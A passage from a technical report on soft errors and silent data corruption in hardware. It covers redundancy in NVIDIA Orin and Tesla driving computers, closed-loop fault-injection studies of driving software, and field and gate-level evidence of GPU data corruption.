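The score is then a martingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A higher true share makes reaching 20 less likely. The engineers can therefore check the score after every injection and stop when it reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. Reaching 20 takes 595 injections if none causes a dangerous fault, and each dangerous fault adds about 140.

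### What Orin's certificates cover

NVIDIA's main chips for driving are Orin and the newer Thor. According to NVIDIA's current safety report, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has completed concept and product assessments of Orin. By these assessments, the chip meets ASIL D for systematic faults, which are design mistakes, and ASIL B for random faults. Soft errors are random faults, so they fall under ASIL B, which has an SPFM target of 90%, compared with 99% for ASIL D.

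The report also gives ASIL D for the Orin board and for the system that combines chip and board, but these ratings come from concept assessments, which examine the safety design and not the finished product. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker build an ASIL D function from two sufficiently independent ASIL B channels, but the whole function must still meet the ASIL D targets for random failures. To check that it does, the carmaker needs the chip's failure rates and coverage, which NVIDIA's public report doesn't include.

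NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab that checks partners' products against several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800. ANAB, the US accreditation board, has accredited the lab as competent, but the accreditation doesn't verify any chip's failure rate.

### Tesla's two-chip computer

Tesla chip designers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented the company's Hardware 3 computer in 2019. It has two identical chips on one board, each with its own power supply. According to VentureBeat, each chip also has its own memory, storage and operating system. Both chips receive all camera images, though half the cameras draw power from one supply and half from the other.

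Each of the two chips works out its own plan for the car. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, if the plans agree, one chip acts and the other validates the action. WikiChip describes a safety processor, with two cores in lockstep, that checks whether the plans match before the car acts on them.

Lockstep cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs. Doran (2021), in *Dependable neural networks*, distinguishes tightly from loosely coupled lockstep by how close together in time the two results arrive. A tightly coupled pair can catch an error within a few clock cycles. Tesla's two driving chips are much more loosely coupled, because their results are compared after each chip has finished its plan. But that comparison also covers the neural network accelerators, which the comparison between lockstep cores does not.

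Less is public about protection inside each chip. WikiChip lists ECC support for the external memory and a checksum on the compiled network program. Bannon and colleagues describe 32 megabytes of SRAM in each of the chip's two accelerators but don't mention ECC for it. At the 20.49 FIT per megabit that Li and colleagues assumed for a 16-nanometre chip, the combined 64 megabytes would have a raw upset rate of about 10,500 FIT, in line with Saxena's "tens of thousands" for NVIDIA's hardware. At that rate, whether the SRAM has ECC is one of the most important facts missing from Tesla's account. The published design doesn't describe self-tests either.

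Electrek (2026) reports that roughly 4 million cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer may need it replaced. Its successor, AI4, keeps the two-chip layout. According to TeslaMagz, Tesla claims that AI4's two sides run the same tasks, check each other in real time and can take over from each other immediately.

### Measurements, certificates and design claims

| Statement | Kind of evidence | What is missing |
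|---|---|---|
| No SDCs in the beam with ECC on (Saxena) | measurement | the GPU's name, the number of events, a FIT rate |
| Orin meets ASIL B for random faults (NVIDIA) | certificate | the failure rates and coverage behind it |
| The Orin system meets ASIL D (NVIDIA) | concept assessment | an assessment of the finished system |
| Two chips compare their plans (AnandTech, WikiChip) | design claim | how closely the plans must agree |
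| Either AI4 chip can take over (TeslaMagz) | design claim | how long this takes, and test results |

Elon Musk made a stronger claim for Hardware 3 in 2019. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying that any part could fail and the car would keep driving, and that the computer was at least ten times less likely to fail than a driver was to lose consciousness. Tesla published no failure data with this comparison.

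Outside researchers have some evidence that protection has improved. RADNEXT's *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* reports that chip designers cut the error rates of GPUs and CPUs by orders of magnitude in a decade. But even outside researchers publish few absolute figures. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* gives only relative FIT rates for an NVIDIA GPU, and slides by Rech give results for the Tegra X1, an older NVIDIA mobile chip, in arbitrary units. Researchers also struggle to get realistic designs for fault injection. To help, da Silva, Bagbaba and colleagues (2020), a group that included engineers from NVIDIA and Arm, published an open-source automotive chip as a benchmark in *Special Session*.

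### How far redundancy helps

The makers' best argument for publishing so little about raw error rates is that a car doesn't depend on one chip. If a second computer catches the first one's errors or takes over from it, an outsider can learn little about the danger from the chip's own failure rate. Whether this argument holds depends on how the second computer works.

Saxena's slides model a standby system, in which a backup takes over only after the main computer has detected its own failure. If λ is the failure rate of each computer and *c* the share of failures that it detects, the probability that the system fails within time *t* is approximately

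$$F(t) \approx (1-c)\,\lambda t + \frac{3c-1}{2}(\lambda t)^2$$

The first term covers undetected failures, and the much smaller second term comes mainly from both computers failing. The table gives the system's failure rate for two computers with a failure rate of 200 FIT each.

| Failures detected | 10-hour drive | 10,000-hour drive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 FIT | 2.40 FIT |
| 97% | 6 FIT | 6.40 FIT |
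| 90% | 20 FIT | 20.34 FIT |

The backup handles almost every detected failure but no silent ones. The chip's silent error rate therefore matters most for this kind of system, and redundancy doesn't make it less informative.

The argument is stronger when both computers run all the time and a separate checker compares them, as in Tesla's published design. Saxena finds that the failure rate of such a system hardly depends on how well each computer detects its own errors. If soft errors made each chip produce wrong plans at a very pessimistic rate of 10,000 FIT, and the chips processed 30 frames a second, independent errors would hit both in the same frame at a rate of about a millionth of a FIT. A wrong plan could still get through if it differed too little from the correct one to trigger the checker, and Tesla hasn't published the tolerance. The checker also needs protection, so it makes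 sense to run it on lockstep cores.

Two identical computers give the same wrong answer if they share a software bug or a faulty set of weights. They can also fail together if they share a board and a cooling system. OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026) summarises reports from many owners that Tesla's Hardware 3 computer overheated or failed after one software update. The reports don't show whether both chips in any one car failed, and overheating is not a soft error. But an update that overloads one chip will probably overload the other.

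Using different designs reduces this risk. BlackBerry's *NVIDIA Announces World’s First Functionally Safe AI Self-Driving Platform* describes NVIDIA's plan to combine lidar, camera and radar, and to run NVIDIA's driving software as a backup to the carmaker's own. But different programs rarely produce identical plans, so the checker has to allow larger differences, which makes small errors harder to detect.

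ISO 26262 requires the car to respond to a fault before it can cause harm, within a period called the fault-tolerant time interval. Saxena uses 100 milliseconds for this interval, in which a car at 75 miles an hour travels 11 feet, or 3.4 metres. At 30 frames a second, the car can miss three frames. A car with only one computer would have to detect a computer crash and recover within that time. If a second computer is already running, the repair can wait until the driver switches the car off. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) suggests that tracing system logs can speed up the detection of crashes, but something still has to drive the car while the GPU restarts.

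A second chip helps here only if it also runs the whole driving task. Teslarati reports that Hardware 3 at first used only one of its two computers, so the driver would have had to take over if that computer crashed. The same would be true if a maker split the neural networks between the two chips to gain computing power. NVIDIA's safety report distinguishes systems that can return control to the driver from more automated ones, which must keep operating until the car reaches a safe state.

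Two chips also can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If neither chip has detected an internal error, the checker can detect that one plan is wrong but can't identify which. ArenaEV's *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD* reports that the newer AI4.5 uses three chips, which would make voting possible, though the article doesn't describe the third chip's role.

If a driverless car stops at every unresolved mismatch between its two chips, the raw error rate matters again. Suppose each chip produces noticeably wrong plans at 1,000 FIT. The pair then disagrees at 2,000 FIT, and a million robotaxis on the road for 16 hours a day would make nearly 12,000 unplanned stops a year, some of them on motorways.

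## Bit flips in a complete driving system

Studies of chips and networks usually measure only whether an error produces a wrong number or a wrong label. Whether the error endangers anyone depends on the rest of the driving software, the car's motion and the traffic around it. In a closed-loop test, the complete software drives a simulated car, and each command affects the next camera images. The measured outcomes are collisions and hazards, such as leaving the lane or following another car too closely.

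A network's accuracy score may not reflect how dangerous its mistakes are. Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that mistaking a red traffic light for green lowers a network's accuracy as much as mistaking green for red, but is far more dangerous.

### What the control loop absorbs

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) built a fault-injection tool called DriveFI and used it to test two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0. They counted a hazard when the car came within one metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. Simulated drives vary slightly from run to run, so the team ran each scenario 50 times without faults to establish a normal range. None of those runs produced a hazard.

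Jha and colleagues then flipped random bits in the results of GPU instructions while DriveAV drove three motorway scenarios. Of 2,400 injections, 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% crashed or hung the software. None caused a hazard, though with a sample of this size the true share could still be about 0.1%. They expect a backup computer to handle the crashes but didn't test one.

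The software recovers from most brief errors because it soon recalculates everything from new sensor data, combines several sensors, tracks objects over time and smooths its commands. In one run, the team forced the throttle to a wrong value for 30 consecutive frames, or four seconds at the study's 7.5 frames a second. The car sped up, then the software braked harder than usual until the speed returned to normal. In another run with 30 faulty frames, the error came too late for the car to stop in time. With Apollo, 20 consecutive faulty frames were enough to create a hazard.

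*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes a companion tool that follows an error through the same stages, from a corrupted internal value to a wrong command to a breach of the car's safe distance or lane limit. Kayotee sets the lane limit at 0.5 metres, so it could report a hazard in a drive that DriveFI counts as safe. The paper gives no numerical results because NVIDIA's driving system is proprietary.

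### Finding the dangerous moment

DriveFI measures a car's room for error as its safety potential:

$$\delta = d_{safe} - d_{stop}$$

Here *d_safe* is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d_stop* is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (75 miles an hour) and δ is 20 metres until another driver changes lanes and cuts it to 2 metres. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes δ negative, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. The same fault might have been harmless if δ had still been 20 metres.

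DriveFI uses a Bayesian network to find such moments without simulating every fault. The network models which variables influence which others, and how strongly. Its links follow the flow of data through the software. For example, detected objects influence the planned throttle, which influences the car's speed. Jha and colleagues trained the model on simulated drives with and without random faults.

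To model a fault that forces full throttle, DriveFI sets the throttle to its maximum and cuts the links leading into it. Otherwise, the model might predict that full throttle is safe, because in normal driving it is a sign that the road ahead is clear. Variables that the fault can't have influenced keep their values from the fault-free run. The model then predicts the car's next speed and heading, from which DriveFI calculates the stopping distance. If δ falls to zero or below, DriveFI adds the fault to its list.

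The team applied this method to three city scenarios driven by Apollo. Each scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting a detected obstacle, which gave 98,400 possible faults. In under four hours, DriveFI picked 561 faults in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. The car's median closest distance to an obstacle was 0.32 metres, compared with 11.19 metres without faults. The paper describes 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian, but it appears to count any distance below one metre as a collision.

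The reported speed-up of 3,690 times compares four hours of selecting faults with 615 days of simulating every fault. However, the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios, and simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours. With all three scenarios and both steps included, the method was about 760 times as fast as an exhaustive test.

DriveFI's advantage over random injection is harder to judge. The team found no hazards in about 5,000 random experiments. But if the fault list contained only the 460 hazards, 1,000 random picks from it would find only one or two. The random experiments also included the GPU bit flips in DriveAV, a different driving system.

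The selected faults were extreme values written into software variables. The most common targets were the throttle command (24%), an input to the controller that smooths commands (18%) and the obstacle type after the software had combined its sensor data (15%). Jha and colleagues don't estimate how often a particle strike would produce such values.

### Why a corrupted weight lasts

A wrong activation normally affects only one frame, but a flipped weight in DRAM affects every frame until the software reloads the weight. A brief particle strike can therefore have an effect similar to the long runs of faulty frames that caused hazards in DriveFI.

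The control loop is less able to correct a persistent perception error than a faulty throttle command. If a fault raises the throttle, the software can measure the extra speed and brake. But when a corrupted weight makes the lane appear half a metre too far left in every frame, the software steers towards the wrong place and detects no error.

Some brief errors also affect later frames. In DriveFI's GPU tests, an object occasionally stayed misclassified for up to eight frames, about one second. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program from Comma.ai, feeds part of its network's output back as input for the next frame, so an error in that part could also persist.

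Driving results can be more sensitive to bit flips than network scores are. Huang and Liu flipped bits in the inputs, weights and intermediate values of a driving network during 100 missions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. As they raised the share of flipped bits, the network's output drifted gradually from that of the error-free run, but the driving results changed much more sharply. This network produces steering, throttle and brake commands directly, with few other steps that could mask an error. The experiment is weak evidence about single particle strikes, because a fixed bit error rate can put many flips into a network at once.

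### Random flips in stored weights

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested 1,000 random faults in each of two driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Each fault flipped two bits of one 32-bit weight before the drive began. They chose double flips because ordinary ECC corrects single ones.

| Outcome | OpenPilot | Learning by Cheating |
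|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 2.0% | no car ahead |
| Leaving the lane by a dangerous margin | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Collision | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Control returned to the driver | 21.4% | not possible |

Learning by Cheating is a fully autonomous research program without safety checks, and every hazard in its runs ended in a collision. OpenPilot is designed for use with a supervising driver, and hands back control when, for example, it can't calculate a feasible path. The two programs also use different networks, so the safety checks may not explain the whole difference in collisions.

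The 5.9% is close to 6.25%, the share of bit pairs that include the highest exponent bit. That bit is the most damaging one in FP32 and may account for most of the collisions. In a separate test on important weights, Schmedding and colleagues found that single exponent flips caused more hazards than double or triple flips at random positions, so single flips are a serious concern in memory without ECC.

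When the team injected faults only into OpenPilot's 50 most important weights, hazards rose from 2.6% to 22.7% of runs, but collisions rose only to 0.5%. It's unclear how much of this the safety checks explain. The paper reports that OpenPilot returned control to the driver in 18.3% of these runs, but its breakdown by type of alert adds up to only about 8%.

### Selected flips at selected moments

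*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAFI, a tool that looks for the most damaging bit flips in OpenPilot's weights. STAFI first ranks the weights by their importance to the predicted path and keeps the top 100. It then tries flipping individual bits in these weights and keeps the one that pushes the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. It repeats the search until it has two bits.

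STAFI also injects the fault at a dangerous moment. To cause unwanted acceleration, it injects the fault when the car is closing in on the one ahead and the gap falls below a limit, for example 2.5 seconds of driving. To cause a steering error, it does so when the car is near the edge of its lane.

In each of the four scenarios, the car starts at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another car. The scenarios are a curve, a car ahead that slows down at an intersection, a car ahead that stops for an obstacle, and a third car that cuts in. The team tested each of five fault types 20 times per scenario, for a total of 400 runs.

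| Bits | Moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Selected bits | random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits | selected | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits are flipped affects the collision rate far more than when they are flipped. Choosing the moment raised the rate of forward collisions by only three percentage points and side collisions by two, though it shortened the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The 1% lane-departure rate with random flips matches the fault-free rate, so it is not evidence that the flips caused harm.

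The random flips in this experiment represent natural faults poorly because they changed only sign bits, and flipping a sign bit doesn't change a weight's size. STAFI's search could select exponent bits and often did. The restriction to sign bits may explain why runs with flips in the top 50 weights had no more hazards here than fault-free runs, although Schmedding and colleagues had found hazards in 22.7% of runs with a similar method.

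It also inflates the paper's main claim, that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. Zhao and colleagues evidently got this number by adding the two hazard rates for selected bits at selected moments, 42.25% and 76%, and dividing by the sum of the two rates for the top 20 weights, 3% and 1%. Some runs had both hazards and were counted twice. The percentages also measure runs rather than distinct faults. If the search returns the same pair of bits each time for a given fault type, the 400 runs test only five pairs.

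The averages depend on the mix of fault types as well, and four of the five involve steering.

| Intended effect | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Steer right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Accelerate and steer left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% |
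| Accelerate and steer right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Steering right led to a hazard in an average of 1.3 seconds, which leaves a driver little time to react.

These tests used OpenPilot 0.8.9, an old version. Zhao and colleagues also tested the acceleration fault on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in FP16. In two scenarios, the selected flips caused forward collisions in 11 of 40 runs (27.5%) and no side collisions. The sample is small, but it shows that the weakness isn't limited to the old network.

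### Tests on car computers

Newer studies run the driving software on the kind of small computer a car might use, while a workstation simulates the road. *ADDT* (2025) describes such a test bench, built around NVIDIA Jetson boards. Its tools flip bits in CPU and GPU registers while separate programs handle perception, planning and control.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), which used the same test bench, found that faults in the control program did the most damage because they act directly on the car's steering and speed. The harm was greatest in sharp turns and when overtaking, and it grew with the number of faults. Faults in perception did the least damage. DriveFI's list suggests the same, since throttle commands and controller inputs were its most common targets. FaultGene's test bench injects faults at specified places and runs simpler driving software, so its results may not apply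 to random strikes on a commercial system.

Tests on the bench also suggest how losing camera frames affects a car, which might happen if it discarded a frame after detecting an error. Yuan and Kurdahi reprint results for the same separate-program system, which completed at least 97% of missions in all three scenarios with 1% of frames missing. With 10% missing, it completed 94% of missions when following another car but only 55% when overtaking.

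FaultGene uses a language model to write the test scenarios. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that this cuts the preparation time for each fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. In the generated tests, control faults were again the most harmful, followed by planning and perception faults. The team trained the generator on scenarios that it had corrected against runs on the same test bench, so this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier ranking.

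### From simulated collisions to real roads

ECC would correct or detect many of the errors in these experiments. The double flips that Schmedding and colleagues injected lie in one weight, so ordinary ECC would detect them, and the software could reload the weights or alert the driver. STAFI's search, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, doesn't require its two bits to be close together. ECC would correct both flips if they were in different memory words and detect them if they were in the same word. The simulated collisions therefore apply mainly to memory without ECC, software that ignores ECC warnings, or larger groups of flips that ECC fails to detect.

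Zhao and colleagues also don't describe a driver who takes over or an independent emergency brake. Either could prevent some of the collisions, though probably fewer of those caused by fast steering errors. A second computer with its own copy of the weights could also reveal the error. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* proposes a form of redundancy that needs fewer resources because it uses the similarity of sensor data over time.

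Clipping the network's internal values helps with some faults. Schmedding and colleagues added the clipping method Ranger to Learning by Cheating and tested four damaging weight faults. For faults in layers 10 and 30, collisions fell from 100% of runs to zero. Clipping helped much less near the output, where a clipped value can still produce a badly wrong path. Collisions stayed at 100% for a fault in layer 37 and fell only from 84.7% to 78.4% for one in layer 38.

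None of these results gives a collision rate for real cars. STAFI shows how much harm a carefully chosen flip can do, but not what share of random flips would do as much. Random injection could measure that share, but closed-loop tests are slow. Yuan and Kurdahi assume 12 minutes per run, including setup. Suppose 0.1% of random faults cause a collision, as in the OpenPilot test. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence would take about 384,000 runs, or nearly nine years on one test bench.

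## A data-centre GPU at gate level, and corruption in the field

Data-centre operators find silent corruption in everyday use. They trace most of it to defective or ageing chips, which make errors repeatedly, so few of these cases are soft errors. NVIDIA's gate-level simulation of a data-centre GPU also deals with defects, but it is still useful for studying soft errors because a wrong value passes through the same circuits whatever caused it.

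### Reports from data centres

Google and Meta both drew attention to the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google. The cores usually worked correctly but occasionally gave a wrong result, which the team blamed on minor manufacturing defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that a machine at Meta sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

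Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 corrupted data silently. Tests before the machines entered service caught 90% of the faulty ones.

Operators have since reported silent corruption in AI training too. According to *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025), Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,000 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* attributes 1.4% of them, or about six, to silent corruption. Google reported a silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures include only errors that engineers noticed.

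In 2025 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, published a paper on silent corruption in AI. Its authors came from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*. The paper's definition of silent corruption covers hardware faults of any cause, so it includes particle strikes as well as defects. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024), an earlier article from the same group, lists manufacturing defects, ageing components and environmental factors as causes.

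### How much could radiation explain?

The best evidence comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a system that checks computations while a language model trains. Training software often calculates an intermediate result twice to avoid storing it, and the system compares the two versions. It also checks a sample of matrix multiplications with a checksum. If *C* = *AB*, then

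$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

where **1** is a column of ones. In other words, adding up each row of *C* must give the same result as multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, the system repeats part of the multiplication to confirm the error.

In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. It compares each result with a second computation, so it could also have caught a one-off error caused by a particle. But Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it occurred.

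Repeated incidents on the same GPUs also suggest defects. If 18 particles struck at random among 10,000 GPUs, roughly the size of the largest training jobs, the chance of any GPU being hit twice would be about 1.5%. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs. Removing them wouldn't have reduced the rate of particle strikes on the remaining GPUs.

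Finding no one-off errors in 35 million hours gives a 95% upper limit of about three errors, or 86 FIT per GPU. Radiation could therefore account for at most about one in seven of the errors this system detects. Its share of all silent errors could be larger, because the system doesn't check every computation and is more likely to miss a single error from a particle strike than the repeated errors of a defective GPU.

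A rough prediction from beam data is similar. The proton test of Google's Trillium chip suggested about 100 FIT at sea level. At that rate, radiation would have caused three or four silent errors in ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours and about two in Llama 3's 21 million. Most would probably not have interrupted training, so radiation may not have caused any of Llama 3's six interruptions.

Meta (2025) suggests that radiation accounts for a much smaller share. It puts soft errors at one fault per million devices and silent corruption at about one per thousand, mainly from silicon defects. It gives no time period for either figure. If the period were a year, the soft-error rate would be only 0.1 FIT, about a thousandth of the Trillium estimate, so the figure may cover only some soft errors.

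Most fleet tests can't settle the question because they look only for faults that recur. Alibaba's rate includes only processors that the manufacturer confirmed were faulty, which excludes soft errors almost by definition.

ByteDance's data also suggest that ageing matters. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs in detail. Only 25% of the cases they tracked appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year. The GPU maker's analysis points to electrical stress from heavy computing, which gradually changes circuit resistance. Some late cases could instead be old defects that rarely caused an error. But once a GPU began to corrupt data, its error rate usually rose, which supports the ageing explanation.

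### Telling a defect from a particle strike

A defect can cause errors so rarely that each one looks like a one-off event. Zheng and colleagues replayed the computations that had gone wrong on each GPU. Some GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Ruling out such a rare defect with 95% confidence would take about 300 million replays without an error.

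A faulty chip can also make errors only under certain conditions. One of Alibaba's processors failed a particular test only above 59°C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. A faulty GPU at ByteDance made errors only when the numbers it multiplied were in certain ranges. Another passed every diagnostic test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. In a comparison by Lei and colleagues, the GPU maker's diagnostic tests found only two of eight faulty machines.

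The cause may not be clear from the error itself either. On one of these eight machines, a single bit flipped in a number stored in the GPU's memory, and ECC didn't report it. Lei and colleagues attribute the flip to a memory fault, but an uncorrected particle strike would look the same.

Engineers also have to rule out software bugs and design flaws. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a tool for finding faulty processors, distinguishes logic bugs in a processor's design from electrical defects, which affect only one or several chips. Running the same program on another chip of the same design can separate these two causes, but it can't separate a rare defect from a particle strike, since the second chip gives the right answer in both cases.

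### Stuck wires in two GPU cores

Tung, Huang and colleagues ran the simulations for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* at NVIDIA, using a gate-level model of an unnamed data-centre GPU. The model was reduced to two streaming multiprocessors, the GPU's cores, each with its own scheduler, arithmetic units, tensor cores and cache. ECC protected the caches and memory.

Each simulation held one wire at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran one of 63 small programs. Each program performed one kind of operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. The team then compared the output memory with that of the golden run.

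To save time, the team skipped faults that a program's inputs couldn't expose. For one typical program, this cut the number of candidate faults from 6,925 to 1,507. The campaign still took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang, so nearly half of the faults with a visible effect produced no warning.

The 25,000 silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case.

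| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another incorrect number | 48.31% |
| Positive or negative infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result) | 0.39% |

These are shares of wrong values rather than faults, so programs with large outputs dominate them. The outputs ranged from 1.8 kilobytes, or a few hundred values, to 64 megabytes. One fault that wiped half of the largest output would add about 8 million wrong values, more than 1% of the total.

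Infinity and NaN together make up 1.01% of the wrong values. The team concludes that software checks for these special values may catch only a small part of silent corruption. This doesn't follow from the percentage alone, because a single NaN is enough to flag an output with thousands of wrong values. ByteDance's experience supports the conclusion more directly, since only three of its 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN in the training loss.

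The team gives two reasons why special values are rare. The more convincing one is that exponent circuits are simpler than mantissa circuits, so they offer fewer places for a fault. The measurements fit this, since the high-order bits flipped least often. The other reason is that every exponent bit must be 1, which the team says takes many flips from a typical value. But an FP32 number between 1 and 2 has the stored exponent 01111111, so it needs only one flip.

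### Several flipped bits at once

For every hardware unit, single-bit flips made up at most 40% of the wrong values that were neither zero nor special. The paper contrasts this with Alibaba's processors, where the share was 72% for 80-bit floating-point numbers and 98% for FP32.

The two studies counted errors differently. Wang and colleagues' figures cover only recurring patterns, in which the same bits flipped in more than 5% of the errors from one processor and test. They exclude errors that changed different bits each time, which may involve more bits, so the contrast between GPUs and processors is probably smaller than it looks.

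The size of an error is also hard to judge from the number of flipped bits. In FP32, the number 1 and the next number below it, about 0.99999994, differ in 24 of their 32 bits. Most of the floating-point errors at Alibaba were small, and about 80% of the FP32 errors changed the value by less than 5%.

### Repeating addresses and blank regions

In the simulations, the wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory. These intervals were 2, 4, 8 and 16, depending on the faulty unit and the number format. The 32 threads of a warp usually write to neighbouring addresses, so if one circuit handles every eighth thread, a stuck wire in that circuit could corrupt addresses 3, 11, 19, 27 and so on through the whole output.

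ByteDance found a similar pattern on a real defective GPU. In a 768-by-2,048 result matrix, errors recurred at regular intervals in both directions, usually in groups of four neighbouring values. Lei and colleagues traced them to the matrix circuits of one execution unit. The same unit gave correct results when it used its ordinary arithmetic circuits.

Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a core's output, because this logic assigns work to many threads. The output memory held zeros before each program started, so if a fault cancelled a task or sent its results to the wrong address, the missing results appeared as blocks of zeros. Faults in the arithmetic units and data buffers more often produced wrong nonzero values.

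The large share of zeros therefore depends partly on how the test was set up. In a running neural network, the same memory might still hold results from an earlier layer or image. Those old numbers could pass a range check and do more harm than zeros, which were the mildest of the multi-thread errors that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected. Filling the memory with a recognisable number before each run would have shown which zeros the GPU had written, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

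The size of the blank regions also depends on the number of cores in the GPU model. With only two cores, a fault that disables one can leave half the output blank. A full data-centre GPU has more than a hundred cores, so the same fault would affect less than 1% of a large output if the work were spread evenly.

### What applies to soft errors

A particle strike can cause a voltage pulse that gives a wire the wrong value just as a register captures the result. For that operation, the result is the same as if the wire had been stuck at that value. But a particle usually disturbs only one operation, while a stuck wire can affect every operation that uses it and so corrupt many terms in a long sum.

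| Finding | Does it apply to soft errors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong result often has several wrong bits | Probably, for faults in arithmetic logic | The error passes through the same gates |
| Exponent bits flip least often | Only partly | A particle can flip any bit of a stored number |
| Control faults damage many values | Probably | RTL studies of soft errors found the same |
| Errors repeat throughout the output | Mostly not | A brief fault usually ends after one operation |
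| Half of the wrong values are zero | No | The share depends on lasting faults and zeroed memory |
| Each case has 24,000 wrong values on average | No | The fault lasts for the whole program |

Some soft errors fall between the two cases. A flipped bit in a control register stays wrong until the GPU rewrites the register, so it can act like a defect for part of a program and produce a repeating pattern. A single strike in shared control logic can also corrupt a whole warp, as the neutron-beam work suggested.

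The campaign doesn't show how often soft errors would cause each pattern, because the team sampled fault sites across all the logic, whereas many soft errors start in storage elements. The programs also contained no neural network, so the results don't show how often a corrupted output would change a decision.

A permanently stuck wire is a simplified model even of a hardware defect, because a real defect may cause errors only rarely. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of only about two in a billion. The NVIDIA team argues that errors from other localised defects spread along the same paths and leave similar patterns. ByteDance's faulty matrix unit supports this argument for where errors appear, but not for how often they occur.

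### Injecting the measured patterns

Tools such as PyTorchFI usually flip one random bit or insert a random value. Tung and colleagues propose a template that draws errors from their measured patterns instead:

1. Arrange a layer's output as one long list and divide it into blocks that match the repeating pattern, for example 32 values each.
2. Choose an error profile for the operation, the number format and the faulty hardware.
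3. For each position in a block, use the profile to decide whether the value stays correct or becomes zero, NaN, infinity or another wrong number.
4. If it becomes another wrong number, choose the bits to flip from the measured distribution.

If a profile marks four of every 32 positions as vulnerable, each with a 50% chance of error, the template would corrupt about 62,500 values in a layer with a million outputs. Applying the template takes little more computing than ordinary software injection, since the demanding gate-level simulations are already done.

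A profile can describe either one simulated fault or the average of all faults in a hardware unit, but an average can produce errors that no single fault would cause. If half the faults in a control unit wiped the entire output and the other half left it intact, the average profile would wipe a random half of the values in every run. Drawing a different single-fault profile for each run avoids this.

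The paper doesn't test the template on a neural network. To use it for soft errors, a researcher would have to apply a pattern to one operation instead of the whole layer, replace the zeros for missing results with old memory contents, and choose fault locations according to how often particles upset each part of the chip. The researcher would also have to separate the published bit-flip distributions, which combine all programs with the same output format. They therefore mix single operations with matrix multiplications in which a stuck wire may have corrupted the same sum many times.

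## Large language models with injected faults

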